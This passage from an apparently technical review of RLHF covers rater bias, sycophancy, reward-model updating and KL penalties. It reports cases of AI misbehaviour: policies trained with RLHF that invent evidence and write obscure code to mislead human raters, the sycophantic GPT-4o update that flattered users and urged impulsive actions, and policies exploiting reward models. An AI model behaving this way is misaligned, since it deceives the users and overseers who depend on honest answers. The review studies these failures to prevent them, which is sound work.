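| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is for agreement with users who were right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people strongly favoured answers that supported invalid moral claims. Even if the human judgements are sound, a reward model could learn from the many valid claims to reward agreement, and then also reward it when the claim is invalid.

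Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the raters' role explain some of the differences between datasets. But the prompts and answers also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the raters' effect. The researchers recommend checking each kind of claim separately before training and rebalancing the data where raters prefer agreement too often.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to reward it. The table gives this only mixed support. Chatbot Arena's voters and Anthropic's crowdworkers both judged answers to their own prompts, but the crowdworkers showed little preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. Lambert notes that separating the two jobs makes long conversations hard to collect, because whoever is chatting has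 to choose a reply before the conversation can continue.

### Answers that raters can't check

Raters with no bias towards agreement or length can still approve a wrong answer because they lack the time or knowledge to find the mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training makes this more common. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote code to solve a competition-style programming problem.

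The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. For the reading task, they tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the policy was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests. Paid raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

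| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three. The raters put in at least as much effort, using their full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. On the reading task, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. One program that passed all of its rater's tests passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own. The untrained policy's attempt at the same problem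 failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

The study became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found that the reading experiment didn't use an ordinary RLHF setup. The software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy, which by GPT-4o's judgement left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the passage at all, so they could score only how persuasive an argument sounded. Under these conditions, the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly.

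Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer language model that could read it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the added text but kept their other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing information therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the other changes also mattered.

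The original researchers defend the design in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique (2025). They say many developers cut long inputs to save computing power, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. But a rater with three minutes can at least look up a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do.

The critics didn't repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more of these policies' wrong answers still stands. But the reading results are poor evidence about how often this happens when the models have the information they need. The programming result is stronger evidence, though the software also cut about 30% of those problems short and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The reward for programming also came from two deliberately weak tests, not a reward model trained on human choices.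 Wen and colleagues found that policies trained on true correctness misled raters far less often, which suggests that the weak reward caused the problem. A developer should therefore make sure that both raters and reward models have the information needed to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also widen the gap by adding a new kind of human feedback. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

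The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal.

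OpenAI's offline evaluations before release, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a small live test, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the live test and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

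OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and could see the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

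It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to trying new versions early. Problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the live test looked good.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings provide much of what a refresh round is meant to collect, because they are plentiful and come from real people judging the deployed model's own answers. But they record whether a user liked an answer at that moment, while a trained rater follows written guidelines and compares the answer with an alternative. The ratings can therefore be an accurate record of what users liked and still be a poor guide to what trained raters would prefer.

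Adding such a signal could reverse the direction of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward model scores an honest correction 0.3 points above flattery, and the thumbs signal scores flattery 0.5 points above the correction. In a weighted average of the two, flattery scores higher once the thumbs signal has more than 37.5% of the weight. Below that point, the signal still reduces the correction's lead. Before adding a source of feedback, a developer can collect both kinds of judgement on the same answers and examine the cases where they conflict.

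### Better conditions for raters

Hiring experts and giving them time, the most obvious remedy, doesn't always suffice. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), OpenAI had contractors review code that contained deliberately inserted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per example, but they still caught far fewer bugs than CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise answers. The researchers put this down mainly to short reviews, followed by unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

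Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or edit them, wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, reports that a second reviewer preferred the assisted review to an unassisted one more than 60% of the time.

The form of the help matters, because raters may defer to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. They judged 75.1% correctly, while an AI fact-checker judged 87.7% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%.

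The researchers focused on those 280 sentences and varied what individual raters could see. Search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, accuracy reached 86% where the AI was right but fell significantly where it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Accuracy across all the sentences was 91.3% when the AI's verdict was used where it was confident and raters with search results and quoted evidence judged the rest.

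These benefits faded with practice. In a later round the same pool of raters judged 82.7% of sentences correctly without help. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the hard sentences, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered it. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adapting the help to the raters' skill. The raters' attitudes matter too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels suggested by an AI, and those who liked AI less let fewer wrong suggestions through. However, more than half of the participants hadn't answered the survey on attitudes.

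These experiments show that help can make raters more accurate. None of them trained a policy on the assisted judgements, so they don't show how much of the improvement would remain after training.

### Asking a better question

Written criteria can direct raters to what matters, but poor criteria do harm. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced evaluators chose between answers in 100 comparisons. Their choices matched the benchmark's labels 92.0% of the time when they used criteria written by people and 61.0% when they used criteria written by Gemini.

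Even criteria written by experts may work badly as a scoring sheet. *JudgmentBench* prompted a model to write legal documents at three levels of quality, then had practising lawyers either score them against detailed criteria or choose between pairs. The choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and the scores 54.2%, and choosing took less than half as long. This result depends on the prompts having produced the intended differences in quality. It is compatible with *RubricBench*, because evaluators there used criteria to help them choose, whereas the lawyers' scores replaced the choice. A sensible design is to show raters a short list of criteria written by experts and still ask which answer is better overall.

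Developers can also ask raters about correctness and preference separately. When a rater chooses a wrong answer, the choice alone doesn't show whether they believed it or noticed the mistake and liked the answer anyway. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, experts paid $250 an hour answered both questions. Getting them to agree was difficult, so they were instructed to look for omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major ones. With separate labels, a developer can discard pairs in which the preferred answer is wrong.

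But asking raters about correctness separately helps only if they can judge it. Wen and colleagues asked raters only about correctness and offered bonuses for being right, but they still approved many wrong answers. Where a program can check the answer, using it as a verifier avoids this problem. Otherwise, raters need enough information to check the answer themselves, or an option to say that they can't.

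### Whose judgement counts

Some disagreements have no correct answer that better conditions could reveal. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In mental health, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreements about safety to different clinical philosophies, which averaging their ratings can't reconcile.

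Raters may also have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct an opinion only when asked for one. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing such raters may discard noise, but it also changes whose views the data represents.

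Developers have held different views of what raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement from raters who provide independent evidence about what is good. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement, whereas Ouyang and colleagues selected theirs for agreement. A rater who departs from the designers' standard is making a mistake if the job is to apply that standard, but the disagreement may be worth keeping if the job is to provide evidence.

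A reward model can be calibrated only to a particular group of people answering a particular question. Suppose 90% of one group and 30% of another prefer answer A to B. If half the raters come from each group, A wins 60% of the time, and a reward model that predicts 60% is calibrated to the pool but matches neither group. If 80% of the next batch of raters come from the first group, A will win 78% of the time, and the reward model will look miscalibrated although nobody has changed their mind. Training a policy against a reward model fitted to either mix would push it towards A for everyone.

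To distinguish a change in raters or instructions from drift in the policy, a developer can record who judged each pair and under which guidelines, and have the new raters judge a few hundred old pairs before they start on new ones. If their choices differ from the earlier ones, the standard has changed, and the developer has to decide which standard the reward model should learn.

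## Updating the reward model without new human labels

Rounds of human labelling take weeks to arrange, and the policy keeps changing between them. Several methods update the reward model in the meantime, using information from the reward model's own scores, the policy, another AI model, or a program that checks answers. The source matters because a reward model can adapt to the policy's latest answers without getting any closer to people's judgements of them.

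### What a reward model can learn from its own scores

The cheapest approach is to let the reward model label its own training data. It scores a group of the policy's answers to a prompt, and the highest and lowest scorers become a new comparison. Under the usual loss, training on a pair changes A's lead over B in proportion to

(share of labels that favour A) − (predicted probability that people prefer A).

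Suppose a reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, which predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, and they do. Training on human labels then leaves the gap unchanged on average. Labels generated from the model's own scores favour A 100% of the time, so training on them widens the gap. The gap would widen even if most people preferred B. Repeated updates on such labels make a calibrated reward model overconfident and reinforce its wrong rankings as well as its right ones.

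Self-labelling might still help indirectly. If the reward model usually labels clear cases correctly, training on those labels could strengthen features that also determine its scores on harder cases.

### Adding signals from the policy

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M, which feeds the policy's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally while processing an answer) into the reward model's scoring head. They had found that answers with the same preference label have more similar hidden states than answers with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group as a comparison. It trains only the scoring head and the layer that takes in the hidden states on these comparisons, which keeps the compute low.

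The hidden states add information about the answers, but the labels still come from the reward model's own scores. On test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy to 34.5%, compared with 28.4% when the reward model was fixed.

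Huang and colleagues also updated the scoring head on self-made labels without using the hidden states. This raised the AlpacaEval figure to 31.0%, but on summaries of Reddit posts the policy's win rate was 66.9%, compared with 75.3% with a fixed reward model and 81.6% with R2M. The hidden states seem to help, and self-labelling without them can be worse than leaving the reward model unchanged.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose SAVE, which changes how the reward model labels its data. A second output of the reward model learns to estimate the current policy's average score on each prompt. SAVE labels answers that score above this estimate as good and those below it as bad. Early in training it leaves out answers close to the estimate, then gradually includes them. The reward model learns from these labels to score good answers further above the estimate and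 bad ones further below.

SAVE started with a 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model that averaged 76.0% on six benchmarks, and raised the average to 76.7% with one policy and 77.3% with a stronger one. Training for longer on existing comparisons gave 76.4%, so the policy's fresh answers added between 0.3 and 0.9 points. One of the benchmarks, PPE Preference, consists of people's votes between chatbot answers. The score on it fell from 68.4% to 67.5% with the first policy and rose to 68.6% with the second, so hardly any of the average improvement came from better agreement with people.

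The method is also sensitive to seemingly minor details. The learned estimate is trained to predict each group's average score, but when the researchers replaced it with the actual average, the benchmark average fell to about 69%. One plausible reason is that the actual average always splits a group into answers that score above it and below it, even when all the answers are equally good. The learned estimate can be higher or lower than every score in a group, and SAVE then discards that group.

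Wang, Wu and colleagues trained new policies against the improved reward model and got a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 54.2%, compared with 51.7% for the original. They also tested R2M. With the one policy that both papers used, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, R2M beat the same kind of baseline by 1.1 points, compared with 3.1 in the R2M paper. The papers started from reward models of different sizes, so this isn't an exact replication, but it makes the size of R2M's benefit uncertain.

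### Assuming that the newer policy is better

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* describes another way to get labels from the policy. After a round of policy training, the old and new policies answer the same prompts, and the reward model learns to prefer the new policy's answers. The method assumes that training improved the policy.

Two safeguards are meant to keep this assumption true. The developers choose the checkpoint that beats the old policy most often, and stop if its win rate is below 60%. They also discard pairs in which the new answer scores much lower than the old one. But both safeguards depend on the old reward model's scores. If the policy has learned a trick that this reward model scores highly, the checkpoint that uses the trick most will probably win, and its answers will pass the filter. Nie and colleagues, by contrast, now treat a reward-model win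 rate above 65% as a warning because of their failed version 12.

The results were nevertheless good. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, rose from 84.7% to 87.0% after two iterations. The whole gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose by 9.3 points, while small changes in the other three categories cancelled out. The policy's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for repeated training with a fixed reward model. A different policy, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, also did better when trained with the updated reward model, with a win rate of 46.8% instead of 42.0%.

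That last test rules out that the reward model had merely adapted to one policy, but the reward model and GPT-4, which judged the policies, could still favour the same kinds of answers. It makes sense that the gains were concentrated in reasoning, because that is where a policy's later answers are most likely to be indisputably better.

### Asking another AI model

An AI judge's labels can add information that the policy and the reward model lack. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such a judge for its reasoning model. DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and averaged the scores. It kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers were of similar length across the dataset. It then trained the reward model for helpfulness on the resulting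 66,000 pairs.

These precautions deal with random variation, a bias towards whichever answer comes first, and length, but they can't remove a bias that appears in all four of DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. When the developers trained a policy against this reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell, so they used the reward model only late in training. The finished model tied for first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, after a correction for style. That ranking is based on human votes, but the votes rate the result of the whole training process and don't measure how well the reward model matched human judgement.

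DeepSeek's reward model was trained before the policy was optimised against it, but the same procedure could label answers from every new checkpoint. The reward model would then keep up with changes in the policy's answers and converge on the judge's opinions. A stronger judge helps up to a point. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on medical and science tasks in which AI verifiers scored answers against lists of criteria. With weak verifiers, the policy's gains didn't carry over to a stronger panel of AI judges from other model families. Stronger verifiers greatly reduced this problem, but training still made answers more complete at the expense of making them less accurate, less concise and worse overall when judged without the criteria.

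The panel in that study had been calibrated to medical and scientific experts, but only on individual criteria, and it may share some of the verifiers' mistakes. A developer who uses AI judges for both training and testing could miss those mistakes.

### Correcting the reward model with a verifier

On checkable tasks, a program can provide the labels. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, use such labels to update a reward model at every step of training. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and sees the known answer to each maths problem along with the policy's attempt. One step works like this:

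1. The policy writes 16 attempts at a problem.
2. The reward model gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average and makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.
4. A rule-based checker marks the attempts. The method picks one at random from those that the checker accepts.
5. An assistant model rewrites this attempt so that it reaches a wrong result. If the checker accepts the rewritten version, the assistant tries again.
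6. The reward model trains on the pair, with the original attempt as the preferred answer. If there is no valid pair, it skips the problem.

The checker is much better at confirming right answers than at identifying wrong ones. On a benchmark of 1,098 answers, 96% of those it accepted were correct, but so were 28% of those it rejected. It accepted only 63% of the correct answers, often because it couldn't read an unusual format. Cooper therefore uses it to pick the preferred answer and not to reward the policy directly. The mistaken rejections probably cause few errors in step 5, where the assistant is trying to produce a wrong result.

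The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed at around step 120, while its reward rose to nearly 1. With Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The reward model's benchmark accuracy barely changed, from 89.4% before training to around 89.7% during it, so it would have been almost no help in predicting that only the fixed version would ruin the policy.

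It isn't clear why the updates work so well. The rejected answers are all rewritten versions of correct ones, so the reward model never trains on the policy's own high-scoring mistakes, where one would expect to find the exploit. The experiment is good evidence that updating can prevent a collapse, but the advantage over the checker alone is only about half a point, which is a weak argument for using a learned reward model where a checker is available.

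### From checkable tasks to matters of taste

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses verifier labels to update a judge of open-ended answers. The judge is the language model itself, which compares pairs of its own answers against written criteria. Moonshot first trained this judge on existing preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, the company kept updating it on the current policy's attempts at checkable tasks, which it says improves the judge's assessments on tasks without a checkable answer.

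A critic that gets better at finding errors in a proof may also get better at finding false claims in an essay. But a maths checker provides no information about whether a poem is moving or a reply is tactful, so on those questions the critic depends on its earlier training. The description of the method includes no measurements of how well the critic agrees with people. Kimi K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 votes, but as with DeepSeek-R1, people were voting on the whole model rather than the critic alone.

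Keeping a critic up to date also doesn't fix errors that have another cause. *RLVP* (2026) compared a critic built from the same model as the policy with a fixed rule for detecting bad steps. In one experiment, where every attempt at the task failed, the critic caught all the violations that the rule caught. Training with the rule worked on every run, but training with the critic achieved nothing. A frozen critic failed in the same way, so the researchers attribute the failure to the critic's false-alarm rate of about 6% rather than to changes in the critic.

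### Searching for answers that the reward model gets wrong

A developer can look for weaknesses in the reward model before the policy exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents a method for this called REFORM. It starts from the 5% of training comparisons that the reward model predicts most confidently. For each one, a policy trained to give good answers writes a new answer, choosing at each word a likely option that lowers the reward model's score. The result should be a good answer with a low score. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, writes bad answers with high scores in the same way.

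If a new answer's score puts it on the wrong side of the original comparison, the researchers add the corrected pair to the training data. This adds about 10% more pairs, and the reward model is retrained from scratch. The labels rely on the assumption that the first policy writes good answers and the second writes bad ones. The researchers checked a sample with Gemini and GPT-4, not people.

The retrained reward models were more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelt harmful words, but slightly less robust to harmful words in capitals. On 512 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's data, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7%, or three pairs. On 512 pairs from a second dataset, it fell from 68.8% to 67.0%, or nine pairs. Both drops are small enough to be due to chance, so the method seems to have made the reward model more robust overall without making it agree more with people on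 ordinary answers.

Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the answers that the search finds. This may be the best use of the search, because it needs no human labour and finds cases where human judgement would be especially informative. Human labelling would also correct any labels for which the assumption about the two policies was wrong.

### How errors compound

When the policy and the reward model learn from each other, a small error can grow. Suppose people are indifferent between flattering and plain answers, but the reward model scores flattering ones 0.2 points higher. As in the earlier sycophancy example, training with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 then raises the share of flattering answers from 50% to 88%. If self-labelling then doubles the gap to 0.4 points, training the original policy against the new reward model raises that share to 98%. Human labels would instead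 have moved the gap back towards zero.

The error also becomes harder to correct. At 88%, a group of 16 answers has an 87% chance of including at least one plain answer. At 98%, the chance is about 25%, so most groups contain no comparison that could reveal the bias to any judge.

Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that a policy trained to maximise reward naturally produces answers that expose the reward model's weaknesses. They prove this under certain conditions, including that each policy update increases the reward model's average squared error on the policy's answers. But the errors also have to be corrected, and SAVE takes its labels from the same scores that contain them, so it will usually label an answer that scores too highly as good.

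An outside signal breaks the loop only for errors it can detect. Cooper's checker can stop the reward model from favouring wrong results, but it has no effect on a bias towards needlessly long proofs. An AI judge can correct a bias towards flattery only if it doesn't have the same bias.

### Whether human rounds can be fewer

| Method | What decides the labels | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Another AI model | Human votes on the finished model only |
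| R2M | The reward model's own scores | AI-labelled pairs and policy win rates |
| SAVE | The reward model's own scores | Six benchmarks, one made up of human votes, and AI judges |
| Mutual-Taught | Which policy is newer | A benchmark and an AI judge |
| Cooper | A maths checker | Maths problems with known answers |
| *Kimi K2* | A verifier, on checkable tasks | Human votes on the finished model only |
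| REFORM | Which policy wrote the answer | Human-labelled pairs, altered answers and an AI judge |

The two direct tests against human labels, for SAVE and REFORM, found little or no improvement in agreement with people. Both used existing comparisons of other models' answers, so they could have missed an improvement on the current policy's answers, where these methods are supposed to help. No experiment here compares frequent rounds of human labelling with fewer rounds and automatic updates in between.

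Such an experiment would need three groups of policies. The first would get human rounds at the usual interval, the second would get half as many with automatic updates between them, and the third would get half as many with no automatic updates. People would then compare the final policies. Without the third group, we couldn't tell whether the second matched the first because of the automatic updates or because the extra human rounds weren't needed.

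For now, automatic updates are best used between rounds of human labelling, not in place of them. A developer can keep the latest human comparisons out of training, test each updated reward model on them, and reject any update that lowers accuracy or calibration. The next human round should then retrain from the original language model, as in an ordinary refresh, so that errors from the automatic updates don't carry over in the reward model's weights.

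## Limiting how far the model moves from its starting point

A reward model will still score some answers wrongly, however often the developer updates it. The developer can reduce the harm by keeping the policy close to the reference model, because the scores are most reliable for the kinds of answers the reference model writes. The usual method is to penalise the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. This penalty also limits real improvement, so the developer has to decide how far to let the policy move.

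### The KL penalty and its cost

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL,

where β is the price, in points of reward, of moving one nat from the reference model. (It is unrelated to the β in the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted.) The training algorithm subtracts β × ln [ P_policy(y) / P_reference(y) ] from the score of each answer y. An answer that has become 100 times more probable therefore loses 4.6β points.

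The ideal solution has a simple formula. For each prompt,

P_policy(y) = P_reference(y) × e^(reward(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very large β leaves the policy almost identical to the reference model, while a β close to zero gives a policy that writes only the highest-scoring answer. Real training stops short of this ideal. DPO rests on the same formula, rearranged to express the reward through the two models' probabilities, which is why it can learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

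Suppose the reference model writes a certain bad answer once in a thousand attempts. The reward model scores it 8 points above the alternatives, although it is no better than they are. On another prompt, the reference model writes a better answer 10% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores it 2 points above the rest. If all the alternatives have equal scores, the formula gives these results:

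| β | Overrated answer (0.1% before training) | Better answer (10% before training) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 45% |
| 2 | 5% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 15% |

The penalty limits the effect of the scoring error but doesn't correct it. Even at β = 4, the bad answer is seven times as common as it was before training, and the correct score on the other prompt has changed the policy little. The penalty restrains overrated answers and rare excellent ones alike, so β = 4 would have held the first answer at 0.7% even if it had deserved its 8 points.

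### Whether the penalty does more than early stopping

A penalty could make training settle closer to the starting model, or it could lead to better answers at the same distance. Gao and colleagues found only the first effect. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, varied the penalty, and scored the results with their gold model. At any given KL distance, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty, so the effect was like stopping earlier. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

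In his book chapter *Over Optimization*, Lambert instead writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, though training may need more steps to reach that KL. He cites no experiment for this.

More recent results suggest that the KL penalty can help beyond what early stopping achieves. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies on general instructions and used early stopping in every run. A 3-billion-parameter policy won 52.8% of comparisons against reference answers when trained with a KL penalty and 44.2% when trained without one. GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so this comparison doesn't show whether people would prefer the answers.

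The training algorithms may explain the disagreement. PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version. Gao and colleagues observed that this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but didn't know why. Ackermann and colleagues used a simpler algorithm without that limit, so the penalty may have made more difference.

### When a few scores are enormous

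Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly high scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a score t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Extreme scores are much rarer in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal.

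A policy could copy the reference model nearly all the time but, with probability 5/t, write an answer that scores above t. Those rare answers would raise its average score by at least 5 points. The table gives the resulting KL for two invented distributions of the reference model's scores.

| t | How often the policy writes such answers | KL if 1 in t³ reference answers score above t (heavy tail) | KL if a share e^−t do (light tail) |
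|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 nats | 4.8 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.01 nats | 5.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the 5 points, or any other amount, at almost zero KL divergence by writing rarer answers with more extreme scores. If those scores are errors, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the gold reward stays where it started.

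The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL, which could still improve the answers. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL. Once a policy reaches the cap, making its rare exploits more extreme raises the score without increasing the KL, and they expect the gold reward to end up near its starting value.

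If errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the gold reward without limit. Independence is a strong condition, and the result can fail without it. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. Even if those errors are light-tailed and average zero, the highest scores go mostly to middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, so selecting more strongly for high scores stops improving quality.

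Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored less than 2 points above the average and was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would move a language model 13 nats from its starting point and raise its average score by about 0.02 points.

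These scores look light-tailed, so heavy tails probably don't explain ordinary over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it happens because errors and quality aren't independent. But they tested only two fairly small models and couldn't search every possible text, so a developer should check the highest scores from any new reward model for heavy tails.

### Capping the scores

A developer can cap the scores. If the cap in the earlier example is 3 points above the alternatives, the overrated answer rises to only 2% at β = 1, instead of 75%. The better answer, which leads by 2 points, still reaches 45%.

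That comparison favours the method, because the exploit scores above the ceiling and the real improvement doesn't. A ceiling has no effect on an exploit worth 2 points, and the model gets no reward for improving an answer that has already reached the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose real gains and losses are sometimes enormous. Clipping its rewards would teach it to ignore the outcomes that matter most. Clipping may do less harm where the reward is only a stand-in. Researchers training programs on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

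The ceiling has to apply to each answer's score. Kwa and colleagues show that squashing the *average* reward into a fixed range and then penalising KL makes the problem worse when errors are heavy-tailed. Once the average is near its maximum, the policy gains more by reducing its KL than by improving its answers.

The range of answers that people have compared is a natural guide for setting the ceiling, since the best policies in the summarisation project scored near the top of that range. Measuring scores relative to the reference model's average on the same prompt makes sense because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

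### Penalising large increases more heavily

The KL penalty charges little for large increases in probability. At β = 1, an answer that has become 750 times more probable loses only 6.6 points, and doubling its probability again costs another 0.7. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio of probabilities instead of its logarithm:

χ² = the average, over answers y drawn from the policy, of [ P_policy(y) / P_reference(y) ] − 1.

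An answer with a ratio of 750 now counts for 749 instead of 6.6.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a penalty of β × (KL + χ²/2). If rewards span a range of R points, a KL penalty alone allows an answer's probability to grow by a factor of up to about e^(R/β), whereas the combined penalty allows a factor of about 1 + R/β. In the earlier example, the combined penalty with β = 1 holds the overrated answer's probability at 0.7%. A KL penalty alone requires β = 4 to do that, and the better answer on the other prompt then reaches only 15%, compared with 20% under the combined penalty.

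They also give a statistical reason for choosing chi-squared. Suppose a developer knows a reward model's average squared error on the reference model's answers. Its average error on a new policy's answers is then, apart from a constant factor, at most

√[ (1 + χ²) × average squared error on the reference model's answers ].

A chi-squared divergence of 3 roughly doubles the error at most. KL gives no comparable guarantee, because a few answers can become enormously more likely while the KL stays small.

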